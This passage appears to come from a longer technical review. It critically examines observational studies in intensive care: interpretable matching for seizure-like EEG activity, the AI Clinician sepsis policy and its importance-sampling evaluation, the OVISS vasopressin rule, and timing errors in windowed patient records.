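Suppose the matched group consists of the two nearest patients with low activity and the two nearest with high activity. With the learned weights, the low-activity patients are A and B, one of whom had a poor outcome, and the high-activity patients are D and E, who both had poor outcomes. The estimated effect of high activity for this patient is 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points. With equal weights, the group would be A, C, E and F, and the estimated effect would be zero. C and F would be included because they are close to this patient in age, although C was much sicker and F much less ill.

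The real study had eight combinations, because each of four activity levels could occur with or without drug treatment. Its matched groups had between 6 and 40 patients, so a group of 12 would have one or two patients per combination on average. A single group provides little evidence by itself, and the main results are averages over many groups. Still, each estimate comes with a short list of patients whom a doctor can look up, which the AIPW formula in the albumin study does not provide.

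### Estimated harm by burden and by diagnosis

The risk of a poor outcome rose with each level of activity. The table compares each higher level with the lowest, which is a peak burden under 25% or a mean burden under 2%.

| Peak burden | Increase in risk | Mean burden | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to under 50% | 8.0% | 2% to under 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% to under 75% | 18.6% | 10% to under 30% | 17.0% |
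| 75% or more | 22.3% | 30% or more | 18.0% |

Parikh and colleagues recommend giving priority to patients with a mean burden of 10% or more, and treating more conservatively when the peak burden is low. Most of the estimated increase had already appeared between 2% and 10%, so the estimates are not evidence for a threshold at 10% in particular. These lower categories are also narrow given the neural network's error rates. On segments that experts had labelled by hand, it found 73% of the epileptiform ones and wrongly marked 19% of the others.

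It is unclear whether the increases are relative or in percentage points. When the team varied the boundaries between the categories of peak burden, the estimated risk of a poor outcome stayed between 53% and 60% for the lowest category and between 64.5% and 70.5% for the highest. The gap is therefore at most 17.5 points, which would fit a relative increase of 22% better than an absolute one.

The paper gives standard deviations of 0.92 for the 22.3% figure and 1.93 for the 13.5% figure instead of confidence intervals. These are too small to reflect the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of patients. Even a plain comparison of all 307 patients in the lowest category of peak burden with all 451 in the highest would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about 7 points either way. The study's comparison relies on the untreated patients in these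 categories, so its uncertainty is probably larger.

High peak activity appeared to do more harm to patients with brain damage from lack of oxygen or another acquired brain injury. Most other differences between diagnoses were not statistically significant, and the paper shows the subgroup effects only as bars without intervals. The study's first version, *Why Interpretable Causal Inference Is Important for High-Stakes Decision Making* (Parikh, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), instead reported greater harm in patients with brain infections or toxic-metabolic encephalopathy, a general disturbance of brain function. It also found a larger effect in men, but the later analysis did not.

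Both versions used 995 patients from the same hospital, but they defined treatment and some levels of activity differently. The average effect was in the same direction in both, and in the first version it was 16.7% for the highest peak burden. The subgroup findings changed, but the team suggested inflammation as the explanation both times. Doctors have little reason yet to treat patients differently based on these subgroups.

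### What the neurologists saw in the charts

The team argues that doctors can check each step of an interpretable method and trace a suspicious result to its source. If the patients in a matched group have little in common, the distance weights may be wrong, and if a recorded burden looks implausible, the EEG processing may be at fault. Such checks are harder with flexible machine-learning methods, and Parikh and colleagues' matching method was about as accurate as those methods in their simulations.

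Three neurologists reviewed the same three randomly chosen groups, each with 11 or 12 patients. They read the hospital admission summaries, which the algorithm had not used, and estimated each patient's prognosis and chance of high epileptiform activity. A group would fail if they found a medical difference serious enough to invalidate the comparison, but no group failed.

Their notes are less reassuring. They remarked that the patients' risk of high activity varied widely in the first and third groups. This may not matter much in the first group, because the patients had similar prognoses. It is more worrying in the third, where the patients also varied more in severity and prognosis. The reviewers sometimes disagreed, too. For one 86-year-old man, they put the chance of high activity at 80–100%, 60–80% and 20–40%.

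In the first version of the study, the neurologists judged one of three groups to be loosely matched. This group included a man in a coma after a cardiac arrest and a man with epilepsy whose thinking was normal between seizures. A doctor can immediately spot this mismatch, which an average effect would hide. The neurologists also ranked the groups from tightest to loosest in the same order as the algorithm, although with only three groups this would happen by chance one time in six.

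Three groups are a small sample. If one group in five were badly matched, three groups chosen at random would all be well matched about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). All three reviewers also co-wrote the study, so a review by outside neurologists would be stronger evidence.

Admission summaries also omit later events, such as a decision to stop life support. According to *Quantitative artifact reduction and pharmacologic paralysis improve detection of EEG epileptiform activity*, most patients who die after a cardiac arrest die after doctors withdraw care. If doctors also withheld anti-seizure drugs from patients they thought beyond help, the analysis would count those patients as untreated with poor outcomes. If those patients had high seizure-like activity, the activity would look more harmful than it is.

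### Poor matches and the drug model

The analysis dropped any matched group whose farthest member was too far from the patient of interest. The team set the limit equal to the number of matching variables, to remove patients who were outliers on all of them. This is a lenient rule, and the choice of cutoff can change an estimate considerably. Parikh and colleagues tested their method on a job training programme that had raised earnings by $886 in an experiment. With a non-experimental comparison group, the method estimated $608 from all matched groups and $892 after they used a rule-of-thumb cutoff to remove the loosely matched ones.

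The drug model is harder for a doctor to check, and the main result depends on it. When the team matched on every characteristic except the drug parameters, the risk no longer rose clearly with each level of activity. Simple averages, logistic regression and matching on propensity scores did not show a steady rise either. Parikh and colleagues see this as a reason to adjust for the drug parameters and prefer their method. They may be right, but the drug model could also have produced part of the trend, and the team had no trial to check it against.

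As written, the model has no term for how much activity a patient would have without drugs. If every drug concentration is zero, it predicts activity 100% of the time. A patient who has little activity because the injury is mild can therefore look like one who responds very well to a small dose. The estimated responsiveness then partly measures the activity, which is the exposure under study.

The data also can't show how patients would respond to a drug they never received. Levetiracetam's ED50 was among the five variables with the largest weights, yet 375 of the 995 patients never received the drug. Drug combinations are another problem because the formula adds the drugs' effects. Two drugs that each removed 60% of the activity would together leave an impossible −20%. In the study, 353 patients received both levetiracetam and propofol. The team acknowledges that the model leaves out drug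 interactions and changes in a patient's response over time.

Another heavily weighted variable was the worst coma score in the first 24 hours. Epileptiform activity and sedatives can both lower this score, so matching on it may remove part of the effect that the study was meant to measure.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The method assumes that the records contain every important confounder. The team tested how far the result depends on this assumption with the formula

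q(e) = ψ ln(e + 1)

Here e is the peak burden, from 0 to 1, and q(e) is the hidden difference between the risk of patients who had that burden and the risk other patients would have if they had the same burden. A positive ψ means that patients with high activity would have done worse anyway. The team corrected the outcomes for this difference and repeated the analysis with values of ψ from −1 to 1.

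The highest level of activity always had a worse estimated outcome than the lowest, and the difference remained statistically significant for ψ up to 0.5. For a patient with continuous activity, a ψ of 0.5 means a hidden difference of about 35 percentage points (0.5 × ln 2), so a confounder of this form would have to be strong to explain the finding. However, the test assumes that the hidden difference grows smoothly with activity, and it cannot reveal errors in the drug model, which it keeps unchanged.

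### Trials of treatment

The benefit of treating the activity may be smaller than the harm it does untreated, because drugs may suppress it only partly and have side effects. The TELSTAR trial tested treatment directly in 172 comatose survivors of cardiac arrest. *How many patients do you need?* (Parikh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90% of patients had a poor outcome when doctors tried to suppress the activity for at least 48 hours, compared with 92% under standard care.

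Cardiac arrest often causes brain damage from lack of oxygen, one of the conditions in which the 2023 analysis found the most harm. The trial provides little support for that finding, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit. When planning it, the investigators assumed that 99% of patients would do badly under standard care and hoped to lower that by 7 percentage points.

Parikh and colleagues also simulated trials, using records of 48 patients with epileptiform activity after bleeding from a brain aneurysm. A trial comparing propofol with placebo would need 1,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, and one comparing two doses of levetiracetam would need more than 4,000. They conclude that such trials may be infeasible for now, and that a placebo group would probably be considered unethical because there is evidence that the activity worsens outcomes.

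That evidence includes the team's 2023 study, and a trial would help test its conclusions. In ordinary care, 16 of the 48 patients received no anti-seizure treatment. Doctors seem uncertain enough about the benefit that a trial with an untreated group may be easier to justify than the team suggests.

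## Learned dosing rules for septic shock: the AI Clinician and the vasopressin study

The albumin, oxygen and seizure studies each concerned one treatment or exposure. Doctors treating septic shock face a series of decisions, in which each dose of fluid or vasopressor affects which dose is best next. Reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning for such problems, searches for the policy (a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient state) with the best expected long-term outcome. It usually does this by trial and error, which would be unethical with patients, so medical researchers rely on records of doctors' past decisions.

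The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They developed it on 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units.

### From patient records to a dosing table

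The team divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. Each step had 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and the treatment received. A clustering algorithm grouped steps with similar values into 750 patient states. Two more states represented death and discharge.

Fluid and vasopressors each had five dose levels, making 25 possible combinations. The lowest level was no dose, and the other four each covered a quarter of the nonzero doses that doctors had given. Points came only at the end of a patient's record, with 100 for survival and minus 100 for death.

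The team then counted how often patients in each state, after each dose, moved to each other state. These counts give the value V of a state s under a policy that chooses dose a:

V(s) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ V(s′)]

T is the share of patients who moved from s to s′ after that dose, R is the reward for reaching s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

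Suppose patients in one state who received no vasopressor moved half the time to a better state worth 80 points and half the time to a worse state worth 20. With a low dose, they moved to the better state 70% of the time. Giving no vasopressor is worth 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 49.5 points and giving the low dose 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 61.4, so the policy should choose the low dose. The algorithm starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state and switches each state to its best dose. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

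The result is a table of 750 rows, each with one recommended combination of doses. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the test data were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%.

The table depends on the counts reflecting what each dose does. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked sicker than others in the same state, in ways the 48 variables miss, the counts are confounded by indication. The counts are also small, since 13,666 training admissions of about 14 steps each gave an average of roughly 260 steps per state, or ten per combination of state and dose. The team excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.

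Even how the states are defined can change the recommended treatment. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a 100-state policy from similar sepsis data, then repeated the clustering from different random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. Two policies that picked at random from the 25 treatment combinations would agree 4% of the time.

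### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's performance using records of patients who were treated differently. The simplest approach calculates the policy's value from the same counts used to derive the policy, but this tends to overestimate the value. In Gottesman and colleagues' analysis, such estimates were higher than the value would have been if every patient had survived.

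The AI Clinician team used a form of importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's recommendations. The probability of a patient's whole history is the product of the probabilities of the starting state, of each dose and of each move to the next state. Only the dose probabilities depend on who is choosing the treatment. When one divides the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the doctors, everything else cancels:

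w = Π π₁(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π₁ is the new policy's probability of choosing the dose that the patient received at step t, π₀ is the doctors' probability of choosing it, and Π multiplies the ratios across all steps. A history that is ten times as likely under the new policy as under the doctors' policy gets a weight of ten. The average of w times the reward is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's value if the states capture all the confounders and the doctors' probabilities are right.

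But few histories match the policy. Suppose the policy always recommends a single dose, and doctors chose that dose with probability 0.2 at each of five steps. Only 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of patients would match throughout, and each would have a weight of 1/0.2⁵ = 3,125. All other patients would have a weight of zero. Among 10,000 patients, about three would match. If all three survived, the estimated value would be 3 × 3,125 × 100 / 10,000 = 94 points. If one of the three died, it would be 31. If four patients matched and all survived, it would be 125, above the highest possible value of 100.

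Weighted importance sampling, the version used for the AI Clinician, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, so the estimate cannot exceed 100. However, it is biased in small samples and still depends on the same three patients. In the example, the estimate would be 100 if all three survived and 33 if one died.

Komorowski and colleagues also softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it chose the recommended dose 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. This gives every patient some weight, but in the example the three or so full matches would still be expected to have about 95% (0.99⁵) of the total.

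Real histories are often longer than five steps. The small effective sample mentioned earlier comes from Gottesman and colleagues' analysis, in which an average of only 25 of the 3,855 patients had any weight. Their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the evaluation relied on a few people with unusually short stays. Even a policy of always choosing the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

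On the test data, the AI Clinician's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Survival scores 100 points and death scores −100, so a value of 84.5 implies that at most about 8% of patients would die, about half the actual hospital mortality of 16.4%. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor alone seem unlikely to halve deaths from sepsis. When the developers later registered a clinical study, they estimated a relative reduction of only 10%.

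Imperial College London's 2018 public announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system matched or beat doctors' decisions 98% of the time. No doctor had yet treated a patient on its advice, so the comparison could only use estimated values.

### Why giving no drugs scored well

The 2018 study also estimated the value of never giving fluid or vasopressors to anyone. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the 2018 team built.

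Importance sampling explains this result. Only patients who received no drugs match a no-drug policy, and doctors mostly leave patients untreated when they are not very ill. These patients' good outcomes then count as evidence for treating no one. In Gottesman and colleagues' own analysis, one estimator had also ranked never treating above every other policy.

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician's score could be inflated in the same way. Some very ill patients die despite good care. If the policy recommends a different treatment from the one their doctors gave, their deaths get almost no weight in its score, while the doctors' score includes all of them.

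Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this explanation held for the no-drug policy but not for their own. They argued that if the bias towards healthy patients were strong, the AI Clinician would mostly recommend no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This is a fair point about the policy, but it does not show whether the patients whose treatment matched it were typical. Reporting those patients' number, severity and length of stay would have been a better answer.

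The reply did report that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. The team offered this as evidence that the system avoids rare decisions, but in nearly a third of states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less. Full matches must be very rare for patients who pass through several such states.

The team had also picked the final policy from 500 candidates because its estimated range had the highest lower end. Testing that policy on other hospitals guards against a lucky choice, but would not detect a bias that works the same way in both databases. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), which presents another sepsis policy, leaves out this kind of evaluation. It warns that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients could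 get a very high score because doctors so rarely do that.

### Lower mortality when the doses matched

Komorowski and colleagues had a second argument for their policy. In the test data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and it rose in a U-shaped curve as the doses moved further away in either direction.

Gottesman and colleagues drew the same chart for a policy they had learned and for two obviously bad policies, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. All three produced a U-shaped curve, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable.

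Confounding by indication is the main reason. Very sick patients get large doses and often die, so departing from any policy that mostly recommends small doses will look deadly. Most policies built on a grid like the AI Clinician's recommend small doses, because a few patients receive far more than the rest, which leaves three of the four drug levels close to zero on the chart's scale.

The AI Clinician's vasopressor recommendations were close to the actual dose 58% of the time. Patients were on vasopressors only 17% of the time, so at least 41 of those 58 percentage points came from periods when they received none. Much of the agreement probably involved patients who did not need the drug. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a review, also concludes that lower mortality when doses matched the recommendations does not show that following the system would help.

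### Low blood pressure and four-hour steps

Jeter and colleagues tried to rebuild the AI Clinician from its published description. Their version used one-hour time steps and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. It recommended no treatment for one patient during a 15-hour period, although the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target of 65 mm Hg for much of that time.

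This example is weak evidence about the original AI Clinician, as Komorowski and colleagues replied, because the model and the patients were different and any single case can be an outlier. They also noted that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no extra vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances.

The objection to four-hour steps is stronger. Vasopressors work almost immediately, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can start the drug, and the pressure can recover within a single step. The averaged record may then show normal blood pressure and a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it. Many other sepsis models have the same problem. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours is "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise with the available data.

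Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to include some points for keeping blood pressure in range, since that is the purpose of fluid and vasopressors. The developers answered that trials of different blood pressure targets had found no difference in mortality, and that treatments that improve such measurements have sometimes reduced survival. Both choices carry a risk, because a reward for survival alone comes long after most of the decisions that affect survival, while a reward for blood pressure can encourage excessive doses.

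Several members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. The guidelines recommend that readers of such studies check whether the algorithm had all the information that influenced the doctors, how many patients the evaluation effectively used, and whether the policy is likely to behave as intended in future. The AI Clinician has an easily overlooked weakness on the last point. The database records laboratory results at the time of the blood sample, so the system sometimes learned from values that the doctors did not have yet and that it would also have to wait for at the bedside.

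### Four hazards

Some of the developers later worked with safety engineers to check the policy for dangerous recommendations. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. The table shows how often doctors made the hazardous choice in each situation. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient is short of fluid.

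| Patient's situation | Hazardous choice | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure under 55 mm Hg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Mean arterial pressure over 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

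Doctors made one of these hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 data points. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice, which lowered the number to 18,929, or 12% fewer than the doctors. The original system did better than doctors on three of the hazards, but the difference for withholding fluid was not statistically significant.

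This answers part of Jeter and colleagues' concern, since untreated low blood pressure is one of the hazards. But the team chose the thresholds for this comparison, and doctors may have had good reasons for crossing them. Doctors left low blood pressure untreated more often in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, perhaps because those patients were coping well.

A penalty also only discourages a choice, and most of the hazardous recommendations remained after retraining. Software could recognize every one of them from the measurements and the proposed dose, so it could block them or show an error flag. The safety method that Festor and colleagues followed allows for such blocks. Doctors would easily understand such a flag, but it would miss any harmful dose outside the four definitions.

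The safety study gives another reason to doubt the estimated values. The original policy scored 99.5 and the retrained one 90, while the doctors scored 0. If survival still earned 100 points, a score of 99.5 would mean almost no one dies under the original policy. In the original study's Boston data, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days.

### The shadow-mode and bedside studies

Imperial College London planned two studies in British hospitals. *AI Clinician XP1* received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022 and was to run the AI Clinician in shadow mode at two hospital trusts, where the doctors treating the patients would not see its output. According to Imperial's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, the target was 15 participants. Other intensive care doctors would choose a dose for each patient, see the system's recommendation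 and choose again. They would also rate the recommended dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The study would record how often the necessary data were available and how often the software froze or responded late.

These are useful to learn before anyone relies on the system. For example, a policy built on 48 variables may fail in a hospital that records some of them only once a day. But doctors' agreement is a weak test of whether a recommendation is right, especially for a system meant to improve on their decisions.

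The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was to put the system on bedside computers in four intensive care units, with 64 participants, to test whether real-time use was feasible before a large randomized trial. Its registration describes the shadow-mode study as already done. Imperial last updated the registration in February 2023, four months before the planned end date, and the study's status is now listed as unknown. Neither study appears to have published results. Evidence on how doctors respond to such advice comes instead from written cases and simulations, such as *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

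### One decision about vasopressin

In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a much narrower problem in patients with septic shock who were already on norepinephrine. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the policy determines whether to start vasopressin, but not what dose to give or when to stop.

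The study included 14,453 patients. The team developed the rule using data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then tested it on other patients at those hospitals and on 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose, so the algorithm received feedback throughout the stay.

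In the outside hospitals, the rule recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors treated.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score (SOFA) at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

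The difference in timing is small, and in the MIMIC-IV data the rule started vasopressin later than doctors did, at a median of 5 hours instead of 4. These medians also describe different groups, since the doctors' column covers only the 31% of patients they treated with vasopressin. The rule's main change is to give vasopressin to most of the patients who never received it.

In weighted importance sampling, the rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors (95% interval 15 to 52). In the held-out patients from the California hospitals, the difference was 15 points (−48 to 129). Doctors can match a single yes-or-no recommendation more easily than one of 25 dose combinations, but exact matches were still uncommon. Of the 8,884 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, 2,362 received it at some point, and only 338 (about 4% of the 8,884) started in the recommended hour.

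Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared deaths directly. They recorded whether the doctors' action agreed with the rule in each hour, and weighted patients to adjust for confounders that change over time. The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) when care agreed with the rule. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, a risk about 19% lower in every hour would reduce mortality to roughly 34%, which would be a large benefit from adding one drug.

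### How readable the vasopressin rule is

A doctor can easily understand the output, "start vasopressin" or "do not start", but it is harder to see how the model reached it. The team used SHAP to rank the inputs, and the most important were time since the onset of shock, organ failure score, norepinephrine dose and lactate. These are sensible inputs, but the ranking gives no thresholds and does not show how they combine. A doctor who disagreed with a recommendation could not work out from the ranking which value had changed the result.

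The AI Clinician has a similar problem. Its developers called its decisions "clinically interpretable" because a separate model, trained to predict when drugs were given or recommended, relied mainly on plausible variables. In their 2019 reply, they agreed that this does not explain the advice for an individual patient. For any recommendation, software could use the AI Clinician's table of states to list the past patients in the same state, the doses they received and what happened next. This list would serve a similar purpose to the matched groups in the study of seizure-like activity. Doctors might then notice that a state mixes very different patients, or that only a handful of them had received the recommended dose.

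A short written rule might be enough to decide when to start vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three: starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when mean arterial pressure is under 65 mmHg at least 12 hours into shock. All three were associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' actual decisions. But these rules start vasopressin only once shock is severe or prolonged, while the learned rule usually starts it at a norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 µg/kg/min. It would be fairer to compare the learned rule with a simple rule that also starts early, such as giving vasopressin to everyone whose norepinephrine dose reaches 0.20 µg/kg/min.

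Another of the study's checks comes close to this. The team tested a policy of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock in every patient, which they had chosen as an exposure that should have no effect. Its odds ratio for death was 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). If early vasopressin helps most patients, as the learned rule implies, one might expect this policy to look at least somewhat beneficial. Perhaps the right hour to start differs from patient to patient, or perhaps the patients whose treatment agreed with the learned rule were going to do better anyway.

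### What confounding could explain

Ordinary confounding by indication would probably make the rule look worse. Doctors give vasopressin to sicker patients, so following a rule that recommends it widely should be associated with more deaths. To explain the lower mortality, a hidden factor would have to make agreement with the rule more likely and death less likely, or agreement less likely and death more likely.

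Several factors could confound the link between following the rule and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that attentive teams may start vasopressin earlier and also give better care in other ways. The model had no information on the source of the infection or on how soon doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. Doctors may also decide against a second drug for a patient whose treatment they have agreed to limit. Such a patient would count as a departure from the rule and would be likely to die.

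The team used an E-value to measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Ratios below 1 are inverted before the formula is applied. Because death was common in this study, the odds ratio is further from 1 than the risk ratio, which is usually approximated by the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.9, which inverts to 1.11, and the formula then gives 1.46, as the study reports. A hidden factor could therefore explain the whole association if it were linked to both agreement with the rule and survival by risk ratios of about 1.46, beyond everything the analysis adjusted for. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a hidden factor with risk ratios of about that size could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt control of the infection or a decision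 to limit treatment could plausibly have effects that large.

Another check found no association between agreement with the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. This offers little reassurance, because sicker patients are more likely to die in both odd and even hours, so the check could find no association even if confounding by severity were strong.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. With two-hour steps, or with equal weights for the parts of the reward, it was no longer statistically significant. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The odds ratio was 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) after adjusting for hospital and unit characteristics in the largest group of patients. Most of these estimates still favour the rule, but they are compatible with no effect.

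Agreement with the rule was also associated with less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). Vasopressin may protect the kidneys by raising the pressure at which they filter blood, but the reported effect is very large. The interval looks too narrow for a treatment that about 1,900 patients received, which suggests that the analysis understates the uncertainty.

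Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomized trials before doctors use it, and *Precision medicine in sepsis* says the same of any AI treatment recommendation. The vasopressin rule is much easier to test than the AI Clinician because it concerns a single decision. A trial could assign patients to usual care, the learned rule, or a simple threshold rule that starts vasopressin as soon as norepinephrine reaches 0.20 µg/kg/min. If the last two groups did equally well, doctors could use the threshold rule, which they can read, instead of the learned one.

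## A timing error that most sepsis treatment models shared

Studies of learned dosing rules usually follow the AI Clinician, dividing each patient's record into equal time windows, most often of four hours, and summarizing each window. *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports an error in most of these studies, which pair each window's summary with the treatment given in that same window. Some of the measurements in the summary were taken after the treatment, but the algorithm treats them as the doctor's reasons for giving it.

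### One patient in two windows

In this invented example, a patient's blood pressure falls during the morning, and a doctor starts norepinephrine just after noon.

| Time | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:30 | 68 | None |
| 10:00 | 64 | None |
| 11:30 | 54 | None |
| 12:10 | No reading | Started at 0.15 |
| 13:00 | 70 | 0.15 |
| 14:30 | 72 | 0.15 |
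| 15:30 | 74 | 0.15 |

The average pressure is 62 in the window from 08:00 to 12:00 and 72 in the window from 12:00 to 16:00. If each average is paired with the treatment in its own window, the record matches a pressure of 62 with no drug and a pressure of 72 with a dose of 0.15. The algorithm would wrongly learn that a patient with low pressure recovered without a drug, and that the doctor then treated a patient whose pressure was normal.

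Tang and colleagues' correction moves the treatment by one step, so that each summary goes with the treatment in the next window.

| Pairing | Pressure before | Treatment | Pressure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same window | 62 | None | 72 |
| One-step shift | 62 | 0.15 | 72 |

The second row describes what the doctor did and what followed. It also matches how a hospital would use the software, because at noon the system has only the morning's readings and the doctor needs advice about the afternoon.

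### More than 80% of papers

Tang and colleagues found the error in more than 80% of the published papers they reviewed, including their own. Researchers in this field often build on one another's software, so a mistake in preparing the data can spread. For example, *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used two public code bases, and nearly all the earlier sepsis studies it lists had kept the AI Clinician's four-hour steps.

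Correcting the pairing changed the recommended treatment in nearly half of the patient states. Gottesman and colleagues had seen an even larger change just from repeating their clustering with new random starting points, so this change doesn't by itself prove that the old advice was worse. The stronger argument against same-window pairing is that it gets the order of events wrong.

### Why new test patients do not reveal the error

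Developers normally test a policy on patients left out of training, but they prepare those patients' records with the same code. Suppose the patient in the example is a test patient who survives. With same-window pairing, the record shows a pressure of 62 and no drug. A policy of withholding vasopressors at that pressure matches the record, so off-policy evaluation counts the patient's survival in the policy's favour, even though the doctor started the drug ten minutes into the next window.

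With the shifted pairing, the same policy would not match the record and would get little or no credit for the patient's survival. Data from another hospital would not help unless they were prepared differently.

### What the one-step shift leaves uncorrected

Even with the right pairing, averaging over long windows can distort a record. Schulam (2018) argued in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* that this averaging biases models in the same way as confounding. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured the harm caused by temporal resampling, which converts irregular records to regular time steps. Of the 50 healthcare studies they reviewed, 43 had used it. Their own windowed data already included the one-step shift, so their results concern problems that remain after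 Tang and colleagues' correction.

Suppose the patient's blood pressure had stayed normal all morning, then fallen at 12:30, and the doctor had started the drug at 12:45 in response. The shift would pair the drug with the morning's normal pressure and put the fall in the next summary, as if the drug had caused it.

Frost and colleagues looked for this reversal in the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading, and 2,049 in which staff lowered or stopped it after a low one. Windowing reversed the order of more than 70% of these pairs because staff respond quickly, at a median of 14 minutes after a high reading. Two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same four-hour window about 94% of the time (226 of 240 minutes) if the window boundaries are unrelated to care. With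 one-hour windows, the figure would still be about 77%.

### A simulated trial with insulin

To test whether these distortions matter for treatment, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. It contained 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. A separately trained program simulated a competent but imperfect doctor, setting the insulin rate at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours.

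The team prepared the records in several ways and trained three algorithms on each version. One algorithm imitated the simulated doctor, and the other two were designed to improve on the doctor's decisions. Each trained policy then treated six virtual patients not used in training. The reward depended on keeping blood glucose in a safe range, with a large penalty for extreme values.

| Training data | Performance in the simulator | Estimate from past records |
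|---|---|---|
| Natural timing | Two algorithms clearly beat the simulated doctor | Close to the truth for those two |
| A decision every ten minutes | Modest improvement with one algorithm | Close to the truth for the same two |
| Two-hour windows | No improvement on the simulated doctor | Far too high |
| Four-hour windows | Worse than the simulated doctor | Far too high |

Policies trained on four-hour windows did up to 60% worse than those trained on the original timings. The last column comes from fitted Q-evaluation, a form of off-policy evaluation that trains a second model on the records to predict how much reward a policy would earn. For windowed data, it predicted 1.5 to 3 times as much reward as the policies earned. A developer who had only the records would have had good reason to start a clinical trial of a policy that was worse than ordinary care.

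The study's first version, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026), proposes three mechanisms for the loss:

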